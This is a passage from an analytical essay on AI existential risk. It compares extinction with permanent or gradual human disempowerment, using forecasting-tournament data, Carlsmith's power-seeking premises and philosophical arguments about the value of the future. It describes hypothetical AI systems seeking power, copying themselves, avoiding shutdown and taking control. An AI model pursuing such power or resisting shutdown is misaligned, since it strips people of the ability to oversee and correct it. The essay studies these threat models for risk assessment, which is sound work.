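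They also explain why one institution might not be able to correct another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. This would replace lost wages, but it would also make citizens depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Meanwhile, the companies that gained from automation could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

This argument shares far less with the argument for extinction through takeover. Both require very capable AI and strong incentives to use it. But gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems that seek power, and it could happen even if every system did what its designers intended. Some doubts about physical power also don't apply, because people themselves would hand over the factories and offices. Someone who assigns a 1 percent probability to Carlsmith's third premise could still think gradual disempowerment quite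 likely.

The earlier inequality applies here too, with gradual disempowerment in place of takeover. Someone who puts AI-caused extinction at 0.1 percent can give gradual disempowerment 10 percent only if she thinks it would lead to extinction at most 1 percent of the time. If people remain prosperous, that figure is easier to believe than it would be for a takeover. This could happen in what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment, where people may be richer than they are today but their share of economic and political influence keeps shrinking. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, so a skeptic who expects absolute disempowerment would find it harder to justify estimates that far apart.

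The argument for disempowerment needs further premises, however. Bales points out that humans would not necessarily be disempowered even if AI systems gained vast power. People could have a smaller share of influence and still control the decisions that matter most to them. Rentier states are decent evidence that governments listen less when they don't need their citizens' taxes. But the rulers of these states still rely on human soldiers and officials, and nobody has observed a state that could do without people altogether.

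Some doubts that people would fail to intervene also remain, in a different form. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society that drifts toward disaster without serious opposition. These accounts include feedback that makes the process worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumor can cause a run on a healthy bank, and fear of losing control to AI could similarly lead to political movements, bans or violent conflict long before anyone had lost control.

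This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the natural end of present trends. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance. They expect competition to displace those who hold back, and think states with advanced surveillance could stop protests before they became effective. Jedlička expects opposition to make the future harder to predict, but does not argue that it would necessarily make people safe. He thinks the conflicts it causes could be among the most serious disruptions.

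His objection applies most strongly to the claim that disempowerment would be permanent. A state with surveillance and automated armies might be safe from its citizens, but that does not explain why they would fail to act earlier, while the state still needed their taxes and labor. Competition between countries is a plausible reason, since each might fear falling behind if it slowed down alone. To believe that gradual disempowerment is likely, a skeptic would have to think that this pressure would keep defeating most attempts to cooperate until people no longer had the power to change course.

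## What forecasters who doubt AI risk say about each outcome

If skeptics doubted only that AI will kill everyone, they would give much higher odds to AI taking control while people survive than to extinction. Forecasting projects can test this because the same person estimates the probability of several outcomes. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and a smaller 2023 follow-up didn't ask for the probability of permanent disempowerment, but both asked about outcomes milder than extinction. In a separate exercise, superforecasters considered Carlsmith's premises one at a time, one of which is about permanent disempowerment.

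### Extinction and catastrophe in the 2022 tournament

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, especially about AI. Participants had four months of discussion and an incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither group changed the other's views much.

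Rosenberg and colleagues give the median forecasts for disasters that AI causes by 2100. "Catastrophe" again means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity.

| AI-caused outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |

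The shares are ratios of medians, so they are only a rough guide, but the two groups nearly agreed on how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. They disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Arguments about desert herders and uncontacted tribes may explain why superforecasters thought extinction less likely than catastrophe. They explain little of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts, because the experts also expected most catastrophes to leave survivors.

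Superforecasters' doubts about catastrophe this century were largely about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median estimates for all causes together as 9 percent for catastrophe and 1 percent for extinction, compared with 20 and 6 percent for the experts. The experts thought a catastrophe of any kind was about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but they thought an AI catastrophe was more than five times as likely.

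Superforecasters in the tournament doubted that AI would cause either mass death or extinction. Both questions were about deaths, so the answers don't show what the forecasters thought about humans losing control.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

Some readers of the tournament's results, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk. The 2023 project was partly meant to test whether that was the problem.

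Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics who had put AI-caused extinction below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the first of them. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material and argued in an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarize that person's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

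The project's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by 2100. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of this small convergence came from persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. At the end, the most worried skeptic's estimate was 2 percent and the least worried concerned participant's was 2.4 percent.

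The organizers chose people who disagreed, so the size of this gap doesn't show how common either view is. The gap also changes with the outcome. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1 percent, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's was 32 percent.

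The concerned group's estimate was 167 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe and 32 times theirs for the death of most people. Dropping the requirement that nearly everyone die shrinks the gap by a factor of about five, but it remains large. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

One skeptic, identified by the pseudonym Blake, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2 percent and that of the death of 60 percent of humanity at 1.5 percent. Blake called 60 percent "a far, far lower bar than extinction."

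Few of the skeptics treated the danger as ridiculous. A participant called Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and others called their own estimates worryingly high. Two gave estimates of no more than 0.0001 percent, which is much closer to rejecting the idea outright. People can give a low estimate because they find the arguments weak after weighing them, or because they find the conclusion absurd.

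One concerned participant cut an estimate from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to an AI takeover that didn't kill everyone right away. The AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, for example, or might keep humans to trade with distant aliens. The participant estimated a 10 percent chance of a takeover without extinction. The project's main question didn't count most such futures, so forecasters who switch from expecting extinction to expecting disempowerment look less worried about AI in the headline figures.

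### Bad futures with survivors

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also ran a survey about eleven possible outcomes for the century. They defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The table gives the median for each outcome except "other."

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
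| People use powerful AI to cause extinction on purpose | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% |
| The population falls below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 4% | 2% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI without human direction | 2.5% | 1% |
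| Moderate well-being | 25.5% | 10% |
| High well-being | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 20.4% | 4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

"Very low" means a score under 4 out of 10 in the median country. The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7. Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100 percent.

The skeptics' medians for the two low-well-being outcomes add up to 6.5 percent, about a hundred times the total for the three kinds of extinction. They also thought these outcomes more likely than the concerned group did. This is the best evidence in the project that skeptics find extinction especially hard to believe, though they could easily imagine AI making life much worse for people who survived.

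But people's lives could be bad without humanity losing control to AI. Most of the 6.5 percent is for harm that people do with AI, and the survey's example was a global surveillance state, which would have human rulers. The remaining 2.5 percent covers misaligned AI, accidents, side effects and diffuse effects on society. Only some of these involve losing control, since AI could damage people's friendships or jobs without governing anyone.

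The better outcomes could also include comfortable lives under AI rule. The medians for moderate and high well-being add up to 39 percent for the skeptics and 48 percent for the concerned group, but the survey doesn't show how much of either figure involves AI rule.

Participants then gave the chance that at least one of the six bad outcomes would happen in each of three periods.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
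|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Over a thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of a bad outcome at 30 percent and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30 percent because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) summed this up by saying that even some skeptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe in the next thousand years.

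That is a fair summary if "catastrophe" includes widespread misery. But the similar totals don't show that the two groups nearly agree about extinction or AI takeover. Before 2100, extinction makes up less than 1 percent of the skeptics' total and roughly half of the concerned group's. The survey doesn't break down the totals for later periods, so the two groups could fear quite different outcomes.

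### When AI would become the main force

The 2023 project's closest measure of disempowerment was a question about the year by which, if ever, participants expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never," which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that they thought it less than 50 percent likely ever to happen.

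The 405-year gap between the skeptics' dates and the concerned group's suggests that many skeptics doubted that AI would come to dominate people in this century, as well as that it would kill them. If they had doubted only that AI would kill people, the two groups' dates should have been fairly close.

The year in which someone expects to agree with a statement is roughly the year by which they think it is more likely than not to be true. A skeptic who answers 2450 therefore puts the probability by 2100 below 50 percent, but the answer doesn't show how far below.

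Suppose a skeptic thinks AI has the same small chance of displacing humans every year, and that the total reaches 50 percent in 2450. Her chance for 2100 is then about 12 percent, a hundred times the skeptics' median for existential catastrophe. To hold both figures, she would have to think that AI dominance this century would lead to extinction or collapse at most 1 percent of the time, so her doubt would be mostly about extinction. If she instead thinks the necessary robots are two centuries away, she could still expect the total to reach 50 percent in 2450 but give AI dominance by 2100 a chance of only 0.2 percent. Her main doubt would then be about whether AI takes control this century.

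Their reasons suggest that many skeptics doubted AI would take control. Their median probability that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 was 90 percent, slightly higher than the concerned group's. Some said AI might still not dominate people for centuries because a "long tail" of important tasks would continue to need humans, as with self-driving cars. They expected AI's physical skills to lag behind its cognitive ones, and thought it might run short of useful training data. Some thought societies might choose not to deploy it widely. These are all reasons to doubt that AI would take over, whether or not people survived.

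The two groups also disagreed about AI's economic effects. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, while the skeptics gave 2 percent. This gap suggests that the skeptics expected AI to change the world much more slowly, even where nobody was harmed. It is not a measure of danger, because participants disagreed about whether such growth would make a catastrophe more likely.

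The skeptics also had doubts about method. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, they tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. This resembles the ordinary listener's suspicion that a clever argument for doom must contain a mistake. An argument for permanent disempowerment without extinction is only one step shorter, so someone who distrusts long arguments about the future will probably distrust it too.

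The skeptics gave a median 1 percent chance that METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group's median was 25 percent. Such a finding would raise two skeptics' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe to 5 percent, Gus's from 0.5 percent and Kim's from 0.02 percent.

Those abilities would help an AI escape human control, but they wouldn't make remote islanders easier to kill. So Gus and Kim must have had low estimates largely because they did not expect AI to escape control. Kim still thought extinction would be unlikely after such a finding, because it is hard to bring about and other AI systems would help defend people. Blake's estimate would rise only from just under 0.2 percent to 0.22 percent, so this explanation does not fit every skeptic.

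### Skeptics who expect AI to take power

At least one skeptic accepted that AI would take control, writing that "when we get to vastly superintelligent AI, of course it will take power" and that in most situations it would be upsetting if it did not. This participant expected AI systems to learn human values because people would train them on human data and new systems would develop from earlier ones that already had those values.

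This skeptic already expects humans to lose control and thinks it will go well, so arguing for disempowerment instead of extinction does not answer the objection. To change the skeptic's mind, a proponent would have to show that the AI's values will be bad, or that people lose something important even if the AI rules kindly.

Flint, another alias, had a doubt that the restatement does address. Flint asked why anyone should assume "relentlessly hostile intent" from an AI to which humans were irrelevant, rather than subjugation or "uneven cooperation." Blake similarly remarked that an AI "need not defeat humanity to use it." Flint put the probability of existential catastrophe at 1.1 percent, high for the skeptics but still low. The project never asked Flint how likely subjugation was.

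These quotations show that skeptics with similar extinction forecasts can have very different views of AI control. They come from a few people in an online discussion, so they are poor evidence of how many skeptics hold each view. The displacement question doesn't separate these views either. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes in its summary of the project that its definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

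### A forecast for disempowerment itself

Superforecasters gave a more direct answer when they reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. In September 2022, 21 of them independently estimated the probability of each of his six premises. They later compared and challenged one another's answers, others joined, and the group gave its final estimates in May 2023.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' final median |
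|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
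| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their probabilities for the first four premises gives about a 10 percent chance of AI systems seeking power and doing more than a trillion dollars of damage, close to Carlsmith's 14 percent. Including the fifth premise lowers the superforecasters' estimate to about 0.5 percent and Carlsmith's to 5.4 percent.

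The fifth premise is about permanent disempowerment, which could happen without anyone dying. The superforecasters thought that even AI systems that had already caused enormous damage would probably not permanently disempower humanity. This is strong evidence against the idea that such skeptics find only extinction implausible.

The figure of 0.5 percent is uncertain, because the product of several medians need not be the group's median for all the premises together. When the superforecasters directly estimated the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, their median was 1 percent, but multiplying their medians for all six premises gives 0.2 percent. If 1 percent is right, and disempowerment has a 40 percent chance of counting as a catastrophe, the chance of disempowerment is about 2.5 percent. Both 0.5 and 2.5 percent are higher than the 0.38 percent that the tournament's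 superforecasters gave for AI-caused extinction by 2100, even though the disempowerment estimates cover 30 fewer years. The comparison is loose because the participants and questions differed, but it suggests that superforecasters find disempowerment somewhat more plausible than extinction, though still very unlikely.

In the first round, individual estimates for the disempowerment premise ranged from 0 to 70 percent. One superforecaster gave a 2 percent chance of trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking AI, and a 50 percent chance of permanent disempowerment if that damage occurred. Another put the same two chances at 60 percent and 1 percent. The first doubted that AI would get badly out of hand, while the second thought it might but expected people to recover, so a proponent would need a different argument for each.

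The last premise requires a moral judgment as well as a forecast, and first-round answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent.

In a supplementary question, the superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would exist by 2070. On that assumption, they gave a 6 percent chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. The question doesn't separate extinction from the other losses. But 6 percent is much higher than 1 percent, which suggests that the superforecasters' doubts depended a good deal on when advanced AI would arrive.

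### The superforecasters' record on AI

All these forecasts date from 2022 and 2023, and some of the shorter-range ones have since proved wrong. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI's scores on tests.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
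|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030.

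This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk. A single mistake about the speed of progress could also explain all four AI results.

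The record is most relevant to the skeptics' timing. One skeptic, James, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, partly because he expected superhuman AI to take longer than others did. The skeptics as a group put most of the risk they saw over the next thousand years after 2100. If superhuman AI arrives much sooner than they assumed, some of that risk belongs in this century. The total risk could also rise, because people would have less time to prepare.

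A mathematics result isn't evidence about whether an AI would seek power or whether people on remote islands would survive a takeover. Someone who learns that AI is advancing faster than expected should still raise their probability of a takeover this century, and with it their probability of extinction. If they previously put takeover at 0.4 percent and thought a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone, doubling the probability of takeover raises the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The one-quarter estimate stays the same because they have learned nothing new about whether anyone would survive.

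More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent. If Bostrom does affirm it, skeptics who relied on slow progress will have to reconsider how soon AI could take control. Skeptics who expect capable AI but think people would keep control of it, or that it would treat people well, could accept the result without changing their minds.

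## Whether permanent disempowerment is as bad as extinction

People with very different ethical views can agree that it would be terrible if AI killed everyone, but they agree much less about a future in which humans survive without power. Carlsmith gave a 95 percent probability to the premise that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though he added that he hadn't thought about it very much. The superforecasters who reviewed his report gave the same premise 40 percent. Someone who warns of disempowerment instead of extinction has a more probable claim to defend, but also has to explain why the outcome would be so bad.

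A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and a further 3 percent chance of permanently disempowering people who survive. Let b stand for how bad the second outcome would be, as a fraction of how bad extinction would be. On a scale where certain extinction counts as 1, the expected harm is

0.01 + 0.03b

If permanent disempowerment is as bad as extinction, b is 1 and the total is 0.04, four times the 0.01 that extinction contributes. If it is a tenth as bad, b is 0.1 and the total is 0.013, of which disempowerment contributes 0.003. If the survivors would be better off disempowered than in charge, b is negative.

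Whether permanent disempowerment is as bad as extinction depends largely on how the survivors would live. In one imagined future, AI systems rule forever, and eight billion people live long, healthy and comfortable lives but have no say in civilization's future. In another, AI industry has wrecked the Earth, and 3,000 people barely survive in what is left, with no chance of rebuilding. In Bales's terms, the first group has lost its influence over civilization but can still build good lives, while the second may have lost both that influence and the ability to build good lives. Bales allows that some disempowerment might even be desirable, and points out that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

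### The lost future

The usual case for treating even comfortable disempowerment as a disaster rests on the size of the future. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes a prevailing approach in which people try to prevent both extinction and misaligned takeover because they expect either to leave a future of roughly zero value. An argument for that view could run as follows:

1. Most of the value at stake lies in the far future, because far more people could live then than are alive now.
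2. The value of the future is roughly proportional to the resources that people have to build it with.
3. Permanently disempowered humans would have only a tiny share of those resources.
4. Whatever AI systems did with the rest would be worth little or nothing.
5. Humans who kept control would have used those resources well.

If all five premises are true, disempowerment destroys nearly everything that extinction would.

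*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats the third premise as the most important. The survivors it describes might live as well as their allotment of matter allows, since a superintelligence that kept them alive could easily provide for them well. But the allotment would never grow, and a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so human minds could never develop to the level of the AI systems in charge. The essay also objects to building superintelligence soon. AI systems might leave humanity with its small share within ten years, whereas people who waited even a thousand years to build superintelligence could end up with much more.

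The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the remaining 1 percent could rebuild and have a long history. Disempowered survivors can't do that, so someone who agrees with Parfit for this reason may care little whether anyone survives an AI takeover.

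The second premise is easier to doubt than it looks. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) estimates that a billionth of the stars would still give humanity hundreds of galaxies and support trillions of people in abundance. Hundreds of galaxies is too high, because the estimate includes every galaxy in the observable universe and only about 4 billion are within reach. A billionth of those is about four galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, people left with that share would have lost 99.9999999 percent of what they could have had.

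Suppose instead that every tenfold increase in the number of stars adds the same amount of value, starting from a single star. With about 100 billion stars per galaxy, four galaxies would then be worth about 56 percent as much as 4 billion galaxies. This rule is arbitrary, but under it b falls from almost 1 to 0.44, even though humans lose the same number of galaxies.

MacAskill argues that a future without such catastrophes could still fall far short of what is possible, which gives a reason to question the fifth premise. If humans would have wasted most of the universe anyway, losing it matters less. But extinction would then matter less too, so the argument gives little reason to think one outcome is worse than the other.

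### AI successors

AI systems might also do something worthwhile with the galaxies. Carlsmith mentions that intelligent systems might converge on good aims as their understanding grew, or that the systems that displaced humans might be conscious and enjoy their existence, or share some human values. He doubts that they would converge on good aims merely because those aims are right. If people build an AI to lose at chess, it won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. This is a good reason not to rely on intelligence to produce kindness, but it has little bearing on whether AI lives could be worth living. Carlsmith thinks people have very little idea how to tell which artificial systems deserve moral concern.

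Which minds count as part of humanity's future is also unclear. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* includes minds that were never human, as long as they develop out of human civilization. It excludes alien AI systems unless that civilization would, on reflection, endorse them as a good part of its future. Two people could expect the same AI systems to fill the same galaxies but disagree about whether those systems had taken humanity's future or were a legitimate part of it.

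*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and closed-minded. AI that shared their aims might handle hard problems better, which would give humans more effective control of their situation. This is a fair objection to treating every transfer of power as a loss, but it gives no reason to worry less about misaligned AI.

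Optimism about AI successors makes both disempowerment and extinction through a takeover less of a loss in the long run, since the same successors would inherit the galaxies either way. The remaining difference is what happens to the people alive at the time. Someone who expects AI to carry on most of what matters therefore has good reason to think extinction would be much worse than comfortable disempowerment.

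### The interests of people now alive

Other people reject the first premise. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome matters because of what it does to existing people, and those who never come to exist lose nothing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates what this implies about whether to build superintelligence. He assumes that the average person now has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, it could reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

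(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent.

Bostrom is describing a successful launch, but his arithmetic also applies to a takeover by kind AI rulers. Suppose that AI systems gave people 1,400 years each, and that having no power made every year half as good. Those years would be worth 700 ordinary ones, more than 17 times as many as the average person can expect today. People would then have gained from losing control, so b would be negative. If the rulers gave them no extra years, the same halving of quality would be half as bad for them as death, so b would be 0.5.

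A count of life-years leaves out much of what existing people want. They may want their children to be free, or humanity to keep deciding its own affairs after they die. These wishes raise b even for someone who gives no weight to people who will never exist. Bostrom does not offer the calculation as a complete ethics either. He leaves the "impersonal" perspective, which also considers possible future generations, for later work.

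The two perspectives lead to very different judgments of a case from the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. A very stingy superintelligence might let everyone die and recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives when it was more convenient. For everyone now alive, this would be no better than extinction, since they would still die. But humanity would go on to have as large a share of the universe as if they had lived.

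### Rule without recourse

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted what might happen once computers got control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people should not want this even if their owners are kind. His argument doesn't depend on the size of the future. It uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which one party dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. The main steps are:

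1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. A superintelligence would have that power, and people could neither contest its decisions effectively nor remove it.
3. So people would be unfree under a superintelligence, even if it never interfered.
4. This loss of freedom would be disastrous for humanity.

A democratic government also interferes in people's lives, but citizens can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow expects people to pander to it, much as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them. He also thinks they would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it would react.

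Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would imply that nobody should want a perfectly good God to exist. He imagines a decadent humanity that decides to attack every alien civilization that might become a rival. One friendly superintelligence cannot act against human interests, so the attack goes ahead, while another stops it. Luck thinks the second superintelligence is better, although it dominates people. He also points to parents, who have power over their children that the children cannot check. He concludes that people should want to be as free as possible while leaving room for someone to stop them for the right reasons.

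These examples are good evidence that other goods can outweigh freedom from domination, but much weaker evidence that an AI takeover would be acceptable. Luck imagines a ruler that interferes only when it is right to do so, and he isn't very confident that a friendly superintelligence would be like that. Most children also grow up and become independent, which permanently disempowered humans never would.

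Sparrow's fourth step is harder to turn into a comparison with extinction. Although a kindly dictator wrongs people by ruling them without their consent, it would be very strange to say that killing them all would be no worse. Domination is a strong reason to avoid the well-kept future, but it doesn't bring b anywhere near 1 for people who would rather live under such a ruler than die.

Sparrow's argument also applies to friendly AI that works as its developers hoped, so a proponent who borrows it must object to that as well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* assumes that if humanity survives, it will live under superintelligent governance, even if people succeed in aligning AI. If so, people will depend on a superintelligence either way, and a takeover is worse mainly because it leaves them fewer resources. Bales suggests a possible exception, in which AI systems set up institutions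 that limit what any of them can do to people. On Pettit's account, though, people would be free only if they could enforce those limits themselves.

### Whether people have control to lose

*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* suggests that most people have little power to lose. A single vote or purchase changes almost nothing. Ordinary people don't decide which technologies arrive or when a recession costs them their jobs, and no society has passed on its values unchanged for a thousand years. Yet the median person is reasonably happy. If people can't influence the bankers and officials who shape their lives, it may not matter much to them whether those bankers and officials are human. The essay compares humanity to the old aristocracy, whose descendants have lost nearly all their institutional power but have modern medicine and air travel.

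This is good evidence that people can live well without personal influence, but weak evidence about what happens when everyone loses influence together. Millions of voters can remove a government even though no single voter can. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken these collective controls as it replaced human labor and thinking. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that people would lose the practical ability to use institutions to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The aristocrats' descendants can still vote and go to court to protect their houses, but disempowered humans might have no equivalent. The essay itself grants that the change would be very bad from the viewpoint of a unified humanity.

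Unlike AI rulers, human rulers who ignore the public still need food and breathable air, so they can't be entirely indifferent to whether the planet supports human life.

### Survival at another's discretion

People who survive only because AI systems allow it could lose that permission and be unable to resist. Bales notes that many of the world's decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity survives, and that losing this safeguard could raise the risk of extinction. Even *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* accepts that people could end up with nothing. A single superintelligence with no concern for them would have no reason to share, and intense competition among many AI systems could gradually squeeze them out.

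If disempowered people have a probability p of eventually going extinct, and b is how bad secure survival would be, then the expected harm is

p + (1 − p)b

If b is 0.1 and the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent each year, as in the earlier example, the expected harm is about 0.33 over 300 years (p = 0.26) and 0.67 over 1,000 years (p = 0.63). This calculation treats extinction in the distant future as no less bad than extinction tomorrow. Someone who cares only about people now alive would give the later extinction much less weight, unless AI medicine had kept those people alive until then.

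Humans who kept control would also be insecure, since they could still destroy themselves in a war or with an engineered pathogen. Bostrom thinks aligned superintelligence could help prevent both, and even an AI ruler with only slight concern for people might protect them from each other. So it isn't obvious that p would be higher under AI rule than under human rule. That depends on how stable the AI's concern would be, and there is hardly any evidence about this.

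The argument has another weakness against skeptics. It counts disempowerment as worse largely because of the risk of extinction, which they already find hard to believe. They could accept the formula and set p close to zero. The rest of the argument would still apply to them, because AI rulers could make people's lives miserable without killing anyone.

### Which futures justify the same alarm

The table compares the two imagined futures with extinction through an AI takeover. It assumes that the comfortable future really does stay comfortable.

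| What someone values most | Eight billion people, comfortable but powerless | 3,000 people on a ruined Earth |
|---|---|---|
| The long future, if value is proportional to resources and AI successors are worth little | Nearly as bad as extinction | Nearly as bad as extinction |
| The long future, if AI successors carry on most of its value | Much less bad | Nearly as bad, because of the deaths |
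| The interests of people now alive | Much less bad, and perhaps better than today | Nearly as bad, because of the deaths |
| Freedom from domination | A grave wrong, but less bad than death | Nearly as bad, because of the deaths |

If only 3,000 of today's 8.2 billion people survive a takeover, 99.99996 percent have died. Anyone who thinks extinction would be terrible because of what it does to its victims should find this almost as terrible. The likely survival of some herders and islanders makes literal extinction so unlikely, but it does little to make such a takeover less alarming. A proponent who expects this kind of disempowerment can therefore stop claiming that everyone will die and still have almost as much reason for concern.

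Only someone who accepts nearly all of the lost-future argument would conclude that the comfortable future is as bad as extinction. The argument also implies that 8 billion good lives make almost no difference compared with the loss of 4 billion galaxies. Some people will find this so hard to believe that they reject one of the argument's premises, which is a Moorean shift about value rather than about what AI will do.

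Carlsmith's reason for alarm is more modest. He wants humans to avoid losing control before they are mature enough to understand the possible futures and choose wisely among them, but he does not think they have a deep right to rule over the AI systems they build. His reason appeals even to someone who can't decide how much AI successors would be worth, because people who had permanently lost control couldn't correct the mistake. It is a good reason to try hard to prevent even a comfortable takeover, but not a good reason to think that such a takeover would be as bad as everyone dying.

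A proponent who gives permanent disempowerment a 4 percent chance should therefore say how much of that 4 percent comes from scenarios with mass death. Nearly everyone has reason to be as alarmed by those scenarios as by extinction. To justify the same alarm about the other scenarios, the proponent has to defend a view about the value of the far future as well as a forecast about AI.

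## When restating the risk changes the claim being defended

If someone warns that AI will kill everyone but, when challenged, says the real danger is loss of control, they may be correcting an overstatement or dodging an objection. Critics who suspect the latter think advocates use extinction to get attention, switch to disempowerment when asked how AI would kill even people on remote islands, and return to extinction once the questions stop.

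### The motte-and-bailey charge

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this maneuver the motte-and-bailey doctrine, after a medieval castle in which a tower, the motte, stood beside open land, the bailey. *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016) explains that the bailey is the position a person wants to hold but finds hard to defend. When attacked, the person retreats to the motte, a position that almost no one would doubt. This usually works by equivocation, where one phrase covers both positions.

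The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped popularize the term, gives an example in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). The slogan "reality is socially constructed" can mean, uncontroversially, that people see the world through the categories of their own society. Someone commits the fallacy by using the slogan to argue that no society's beliefs are truer than any other's, and then retreating to the uncontroversial meaning whenever anyone objects.

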